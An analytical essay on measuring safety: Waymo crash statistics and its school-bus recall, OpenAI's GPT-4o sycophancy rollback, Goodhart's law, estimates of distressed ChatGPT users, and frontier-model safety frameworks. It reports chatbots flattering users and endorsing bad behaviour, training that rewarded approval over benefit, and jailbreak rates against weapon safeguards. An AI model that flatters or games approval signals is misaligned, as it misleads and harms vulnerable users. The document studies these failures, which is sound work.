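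Two fatal crashes in 220 million miles is a rate of 0.9 per 100 million miles, with an exact 95% Poisson interval from 0.1 to 3.3. The lower limit is based on an expected count of 0.24, at which two or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is based on an expected count of 7.22, at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these counts by the miles driven gives the interval for the rate.

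Both the human rate of 2.2 and the for-hire fleet's rate of 0.9 lie inside that interval. Waymo's rate of fatal crashes may be anywhere from 95% lower than human drivers' to about 50% higher. Waymo acknowledges on its safety page that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

Waymo's cars did not cause either crash, but excluding both would be fair only if researchers also removed crashes from the human figures whenever the driver was not at fault. Police data seldom make that possible. Waymo counts every collision regardless of fault.

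Serious injuries could serve as a proxy for deaths because they are much more common. Waymo has 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injuries, but the proxy works only if deaths fall by a similar percentage. If they did, we would expect about 0.2 fatal crashes in Waymo's 220 million miles, and the chance of two or more would be about 3%. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, but fatal crashes are usually a small minority of serious ones.

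Two events are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially when critics of the figures noticed them first and calculated the odds afterwards. Still, deaths could plausibly fall less than injuries, because a careful robotaxi can avoid causing most crashes, but a stationary one can't escape a Tesla doing 98 miles per hour. As Waymo eliminates the crashes it could have prevented, those caused by other drivers will make up a larger share of the remainder.

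Comparing fatal crash rates directly would require far more driving. By a standard sample-size formula, a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference. A fleet with a rate 20% below the human one would need more than 8 billion miles.

### Software updates and new cities

These calculations assume a constant crash rate, but the cars keep changing. Waymo's comparison pools every mile since the service began, across all software versions. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Researchers have done the same with earlier safety features, pooling data on automatic braking systems from several manufacturers.

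Pooling miles across software versions is reasonable for judging the programme's overall effect, but a passenger rides in only one version. Waymo released a version on 20 August 2025 and began replacing it 11 weeks later. At its average pace up to June 2026, the fleet would drive about 31 million miles in 11 weeks. Even with no fatal crash in those miles, the upper bound on that version's fatal crash rate would be nearly 10 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate.

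Miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence about a new version's safety, because it keeps most of the old code and training. How much weight they deserve depends on what the engineers changed, and there is no formula for calculating it. A small update can also introduce a fault that no earlier version had, as the August release did.

New places raise a similar difficulty. Waymo notes that none of its current cities gets appreciable snow, so its record shows almost nothing about how its cars drive on snowy streets. Waymo also has too few motorway miles to publish a comparison for them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after some had entered closed motorway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hundreds of millions of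 miles on ordinary streets could not have shown how the cars would behave in a closed motorway lane.

### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

Researchers had analyzed a harder version of this problem decades earlier, for aircraft. Engineers commonly require that a catastrophic failure of a flight-control system occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, which would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

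Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that cleverer testing would not make it practical to confirm very low failure rates. They wrote that fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement would not help, because confirming the extrapolation at such low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

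Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two would fail together in about three runs per million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. To show that the versions failed independently, testers would have to measure how often they failed together, which is the same tiny probability they already could not measure.

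Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a clean test. Suppose the observer begins with almost no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely. After *n* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *m* hours is:

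P(no failure in the next *m* hours) = *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

If *m* equals *n*, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, far short of a billion. By the same calculation, Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash up to the end of 2024 gave it only an even chance of another 50 million. The San Francisco crash came on 19 January 2025.

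Safety is much easier to test in driving than in flying, because human drivers set a lower standard. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles is about one per 1.8 million hours, or about 550 times the aircraft limit. A large fleet can accumulate enough hours to test against that rate if its software stays much the same, but not enough to test a claim that robotaxis are as reliable as aircraft controls.

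The main reply to this pessimism is that engineers already have evidence from design reviews, simulations and experience with earlier versions before the first car goes out. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to combine such prior evidence with road miles, and found that it can greatly reduce the driving required when there are strong grounds for expecting the system to be safe.

In a simplified example, a fleet has either the human rate of fatal crashes or a tenth of it. An engineer is 90% sure of the lower rate, and a sceptic puts the chance at 50%. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, the engineer is 98.5% sure and the sceptic 88%. The sceptic would need about 210 million such miles in total to reach 98.5%. Waymo's actual record, two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, would slightly lower their initial estimates, to 88% and 44%.

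Prior evidence can therefore reduce the test miles needed only to the extent that it is trustworthy. In one Waymo study, the company's engineers recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study provides relevant evidence about deaths that the road record lacks. But a simulator can reproduce only the situations that engineers give it, and these were crashes that humans had caused, so the study would not reveal a new kind of mistake that only software makes.

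Littlewood and Strigini accepted that evidence other than testing is useful, but thought it too weak to support the most extreme claims. If testing covers a thousandth of the hours required, nearly all of the remaining confidence has to come from judgement. The shortfall in testing is much smaller for robotaxis, so prior evidence can reasonably make up more of it.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

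The cause was software Waymo had released on 20 August. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With this change, the software could treat a car that had stopped correctly for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on while the stop arm was still out.

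Waymo identified the first such incident on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, then on 10 December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Waymo's crash statistics did not reveal these school bus violations. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. The absence of collisions also does not show that passing was safe. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by public schools in Atlanta. For 25 passes without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of hitting someone on each pass. In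 one of the Austin incidents, a student was crossing the street when the car started moving.

The Austin schools asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. School officials and bus cameras had caught illegal passes of school buses that a national crash database could not capture. Waymo could have used a count of these passes to recognize the danger before a child was hurt.

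The passes continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

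Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, so a comparison with humans might have favored Waymo. That would have been a poor reason to tolerate the fault, because the law forbids passing and a fleet can repeat one mistake at every bus. The January case had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall, so a software fix for the recalled fault would not necessarily prevent it.

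On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether Waymo's software fix for 2,895 vehicles was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the filing, in which NHTSA says most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. The number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate or tell whether incidents became rarer as the fleet drove more miles. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix failed.

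## ChatGPT's approval ratings and users in distress

School officials noticed a fault in Waymo's cars that didn't show up in the company's crash figures. OpenAI got a similar warning from its own staff in April 2025, when some testers felt that something was slightly off about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update anyway because users who tried it liked it. The company withdrew it within days because the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

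Sycophancy is researchers' term for excessive agreement and flattery. It is a particular concern in chatbots because many people ask them for personal advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a subtle change in its manner could affect many decisions.

### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI partly shapes how ChatGPT responds through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

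The addition was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company described this as an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

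Before the launch, OpenAI checked the model in four ways. One was an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares their responses with those of users who have the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
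| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions of how the model behaved | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

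The decision is easier to understand than it may seem now, because the testers' unease was vague and the A/B test had produced numbers. But flattery could raise all three numbers, since someone who enjoys it is likely to click thumbs-up, prefer the flattering answer in a comparison and come back. Agreement between the three was therefore little reassurance, just as one arrest-based risk score cannot validate another. A larger A/B test would have estimated approval more precisely without measuring whether the answers did people any good. The testers were few, but they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

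OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum, records its first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, an outside commentary, called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published its fuller account on 2 May.

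OpenAI also changed its release rules. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B test results look good. The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates.

These rules should make it harder for a good approval score to override a warning. But they do not specify how serious the testers' doubts must be, and experienced testers probably find something odd in most new versions. Unless OpenAI agrees on a standard in advance, a manager in a hurry can still decide that the latest doubts are too vague to justify a delay.

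### Four mechanisms of Goodhart's law

OpenAI used approval as a proxy for benefit, and the proxy became less reliable once training rewarded approval. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism operates whenever someone picks a winner using an imperfect score. The winner probably owes part of its score to luck or other error, so its true quality is usually lower than the score suggests. This partly fits the GPT-4o case. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into an update. If it keeps those that test best, their real benefits will tend to be smaller than the measured ones. But this mechanism explains only why an update might improve ChatGPT less than expected, and the April update made it worse.

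The extremal mechanism applies when optimisation pushes a system into unfamiliar conditions, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier essay, illustrates it with basketball. Height generally helps a player, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, making a chatbot warmer and more supportive may help people up to a point, after which it starts to endorse bad ideas. This is a plausible explanation of the April update, but OpenAI has not published data showing how the benefit to users changes as approval rises.

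OpenAI's own explanation best fits the causal mechanism, in which someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Helpfulness and thumbs-ups go together because a good answer produces both, but flattery also earns a thumbs-up without helping the user. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel example in which longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, so a model trained on that pattern may simply write longer answers.

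*Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes the causal mechanism from the others by whether the problem disappears when people select cases with a high proxy value instead of acting to raise the value. OpenAI could ask experts whether the older model's highly rated answers were helpful. If they were, but equally popular answers from the updated model were not, that would suggest that training had raised approval by some means other than making answers more helpful.

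The adversarial mechanism fits this case poorly because it requires someone with different goals who exploits the metric, like pharmacy staff who tick a box to earn a bonus. Users clicked the buttons to say what they liked, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o deliberately manipulated them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related "cobra effect", named after a story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training a model to earn thumbs-ups resembles paying for dead cobras, but the comparison treats the model as an agent pursuing the reward, and this case can be explained without that assumption.

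### Why a winner's advantage shrinks

The regressional mechanism can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose a company tests many versions of a chatbot, and each version's score is its true quality plus independent noise. If the average score is 70 and the top-scoring version gets 78, its 8-point lead combines higher true quality with favorable noise.

If true quality and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, the 8 points could have come from either source with equal ease. On average, each contributes half. The version's expected true advantage is therefore 4 points. With unequal variation, the rule becomes:

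expected true advantage = measured advantage × variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has three times the variance of true quality, the expected true advantage is only 2 points.

The company should still choose the version that scored 78, because it is likely to be better than the others, but it should expect a score of about 74 when it repeats the test. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using one proxy to choose and another, with independent errors, to estimate how good the choice is. In a second A/B test, the errors from random variation between users would be independent, but flattery would raise the scores in both tests.

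### When further optimisation does harm

In the bell-curve case, choosing a higher-scoring version always helps on average, but by less than the score suggests. This can change if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs.

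Earlier proofs had assumed that the error was unrelated to the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found a case where the true value falls towards its minimum:

| Error in the score | Expected true value as the required score rises |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, less variable than the true value | Keeps rising |
| Heavy tail, unrelated to the true value | Falls back to the average, if extreme true values are rare |
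| Heavy tail, with the largest errors where the true value is low | Falls towards the minimum, in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example |

In their example, the expected true value of results scoring above *m* is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ *m*^(*b* − 1), where a larger *b* means a thinner tail. If *b* is 3, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to about a quarter. Surprisingly, a thinner tail makes this decline faster, because any given large error then implies a lower true value.

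A chatbot could plausibly have errors of this kind. An answer that confirms someone's cherished delusion may earn more undeserved approval than any other and be among the least helpful. But the theorem shows only that such a decline can happen. A share of thumbs-ups can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense because it can't exceed 100%, although a reward score calculated from thumbs data might.

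Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. The argument is strongest when developers watch only the score they are optimising. Developers who also track a separate measure of benefit can stop optimising when it starts to fall, but for a chatbot the benefits and harms that matter may take weeks to appear.

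### Whether people prefer flattery

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people rate flattering answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read either a reply that endorsed the person's behaviour or one that disapproved. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that Cheng and colleagues had made either sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies in points on a seven-point scale:

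| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

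Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. An A/B test based on ratings and repeat use would therefore have favoured the sycophantic model, even though it made people less willing to apologise. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

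Participants trusted replies less when told that an AI rather than a person had written them, but this did not weaken the replies' effect on their judgement. They often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Adding a warning label or asking users whether they felt flattered is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

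The experiments are limited evidence of harm. They measured opinions and intentions straight after a single interaction. They also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right. In an earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. The results therefore show that approval and good advice can diverge in ordinary disputes, but not how often flattery seriously harms someone in a crisis.

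### From a small percentage to a million people

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users might be in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users in three overlapping groups: about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

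OpenAI called the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied the rates by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Both descriptions are accurate, but a company that tracked only the percentages could easily underestimate how many trained staff it needed.

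The number of people showing signs of suicidal planning can also rise while the rate falls. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February, up from 500 million in April 2025. If the rate had been 0.15% in both months, the number would have grown from 750,000 to 1.35 million. If the rate had dropped by a third, to 0.10%, the number would still have grown to 900,000. The February update gave no new rates.

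These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have had suicidal thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. In the formula for expected harm, the 1.2 million is only the exposure.

### Estimating a rate when the detector makes mistakes

Nobody can read the conversations of 800 million people, so a company has to rely on software to flag the worrying ones. The software misses some cases and flags others wrongly. Let *p* be the true share of users at risk, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. The share of users it flags is then:

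flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives an estimate corrected for both types of error:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 0.22% of users. The estimate then depends heavily on a very small false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Estimated share at risk | People among 800 million |
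|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.21% | 1.7 million |
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 0.15% | 0.09% | 700,000 |
| 0.20% | 0.03% | 200,000 |

In the last row, most of the detector's flags would be wrong, as in screening for a rare disease. OpenAI makes this comparison itself.

Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough takes a lot of work. If clinicians reviewed 10,000 users who were not at risk and found the detector had wrongly flagged 10, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The estimated number of people at risk could then range from about 360,000 to 1.7 million, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

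Sensitivity is hard to measure too, because the missed cases are hidden among everyone the detector did not flag. In the second row of the table, a review of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would find only about three at risk.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect. It did not publish its detector's error rates or an uncertainty range for the 0.15% estimate, so outsiders can't tell how far the true figure might be from 1.2 million. A later change in the published rate could reflect a new detector or definition instead of a change in users' distress.

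### Testing the replies

OpenAI measured ChatGPT's replies in three ways. It scored them automatically on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, had clinicians compare replies from different models, and estimated how often replies in real use fell short of its guidelines. The results for an updated version of GPT-5 were:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
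|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations passed, August 2025 version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Difficult conversations passed, updated version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Fewer failing replies in real use than the August version | 65% | 65% | 80% |

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A reply that passes the automatic test could therefore still look wrong to a competent psychiatrist. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because there is not always a single best thing to say to someone in distress.

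OpenAI chose the test conversations for suicide and self-harm because they were highly likely to produce bad replies, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 91% pass rate therefore does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of people at risk, or 108,000 of the 1.2 million each week.

The model's failure rate in use depends on how common difficult conversations are, even if its test score stays the same. Suppose the model fails in 9% of difficult conversations and 0.5% of others. If 5% of at-risk users have difficult conversations, the overall failure rate is 0.9%, or about 11,000 people a week. If 30% do, the rate is about 3%, or 37,000 people a week.

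The test can also understate the problem. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. OpenAI also tested long conversations, which it chose because models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable.

Difficult tests are still useful for comparing versions, because they produce enough failures to count. But an improvement may be a different size in real use. On the psychosis and mania test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while failures in real use fell by an estimated 65%. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were much closer, at 61% on the test and an estimated 65% in real use.

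The figures for real use are closest to what matters, but OpenAI published only the reductions. A 65% reduction could mean that the share of failing replies fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one reply a week, there would be 42,000 failures a week after the reduction in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

OpenAI has since reported further percentage gains from giving GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, short summaries of safety-related context. In OpenAI's tests, the model's performance on safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Without the starting level, readers cannot tell from these percentages how many unsafe replies remain.

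### Outside evidence and criticism

Critics have mostly objected that OpenAI began looking for these harms too late. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

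Suitable tools apparently existed. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in 2025 believing that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A weekly count of such flags could have served as a leading indicator. Brooks's experience dates from May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so restoring the previous version did not end the problem.

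An earlier warning had also been set aside because the evidence seemed weak. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a study of ChatGPT users, published in March 2025, with troubling findings about the heaviest users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the idea stalled for months because some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The criticism may have been fair, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needed less evidence than a difficult or permanent change. The same MIT laboratory later found that a newer model responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

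Detecting distress does not help if nobody can act on it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. How long a flagged message waits for a human response would be a useful risk measure, because a more sensitive detector could flag more messages and lengthen the queue.

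In February 2026 OpenAI said that parents who used its parental controls received safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. In October the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the company's product for teenagers. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the safety notifications had failed. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that promised protections were not working, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the product had failed in five key areas.

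Tests like these can't provide a failure rate for all teenage users, for the same reason that OpenAI's difficult conversations can't. But they checked whether a warning reached a parent, which a score for the chatbot's replies leaves out. OpenAI could measure this directly by sending test alerts through the whole system and recording how many arrive and how quickly.

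## Safety tests of frontier language models

Crashes and worrying conversations can be counted from records. Developers of frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also worry about harms that have never happened, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. ChatGPT has been public for four years, so by the rule of three, a record of no such attacks is compatible with a rate as high as three every four years. The models have also changed so much that the earliest years are poor evidence about the risk in the next year.

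Developers instead measure conditions that would make the harm more likely. They test whether a model can do the dangerous parts of a task, how often it misbehaves when it gets the chance, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to misuse it. These measures are proxies, and researchers can't compare them with outcomes the way Obermeyer's team compared predicted costs with blood tests. Anyone who relies on them needs a theory of how the harm would happen.

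### Capability thresholds and safeguards

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published early examples, and thirteen more developers promised their own at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents with risk management in older industries and proposes a stricter framework.

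One scheme treats a score on a dangerous-capability test as a key risk indicator (KRI) and pairs it with a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well a safeguard works. Each pair forms an if-then rule. For example, if a model scores above a set level on a test of hacking skill, its safeguards must block at least a set share of malicious requests.

Both levels should follow from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk society is willing to accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. To turn that tolerance into thresholds, a developer needs a risk model, which breaks a harmful scenario into steps and estimates a probability for each. Much of this depends on expert judgement. For instance, a panel of experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised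 a criminal gang's odds of planting malware in a large US company by 10 percentage points.

A simplified risk model, with invented numbers, shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose 20 groups a year try to use a model to attack critical infrastructure, and none can succeed without its help. Let *c* be the chance that a group succeeds with that help, and *q* the share of groups that get past the safeguards. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then:

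P(attack) = 1 − (1 − *c* × *q*)^20

Keeping this at or below 10% requires *c* × *q* to be no more than about 0.53%. The more capable the model, the better its safeguards must be:

| Chance of success with the model's help | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 2% | 74% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 40% | 98.7% |

Setting any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard strength determines the third. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer can mainly adjust how capable its models become.

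In aviation, a regulator decides how often catastrophic failures may occur. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had stated such a risk tolerance. Each company set one implicitly when it chose its safeguards, and most outsiders could not work out what it was.

### What crossing a threshold says about harm

A model that crosses a capability threshold has shown it can do one step of a harmful scenario. The probability of harm also depends on how many people would try, whether they could manage the other steps, and whether safeguards would stop them. Suppose safeguards stop 95% of groups attempting an attack, and a new model raises the rest's chance of success from 10% to 40%. If 20 groups try each year, the yearly chance of an attack rises from about 10% to 33%. If only two try, it rises from 1% to 4%, even though the capability test would give the same result.

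A score below the threshold is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. It shows that the testers did not get the model to complete the task with the time and tools they had, but other people might. The risk model behind the threshold can also be incomplete. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help an attacker only with knowledge from its training, which is no longer true once users can give it technical papers. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which experts look for dangers without working from a fixed list.

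Measures of safeguards need equally careful reading. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often jailbreaks, messages designed to get around a model's rules, defeat the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

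But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because some attackers learn from failures and others repeat a method that never works. Still, a safeguard that stops 98.6% of attempts may stop a much smaller share of determined attackers, and the share of attackers is the figure required for the risk model.

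### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests into a single capability score, then compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. A company could therefore present a model as safer when it was only more capable, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

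A safety score that correlates strongly with a capability score adds little to what a buyer could already predict from the capability score, and a rise in it is poor evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded. The safety score can still be accurate, since a more knowledgeable model may really give fewer false answers.

Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, yet people may judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design a weapon.

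Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 tested for new forms of dangers that researchers already expected, and only two tested for dangers that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 of the 210 specified which risks they left out.

The scoring was usually simple as well. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, which counts a rude remark the same as instructions for making a bomb. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues also warn against assuming that harm is proportional to a score. Halving a model's toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

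One of their remedies is to combine a benchmark result with how often the relevant requests occur in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

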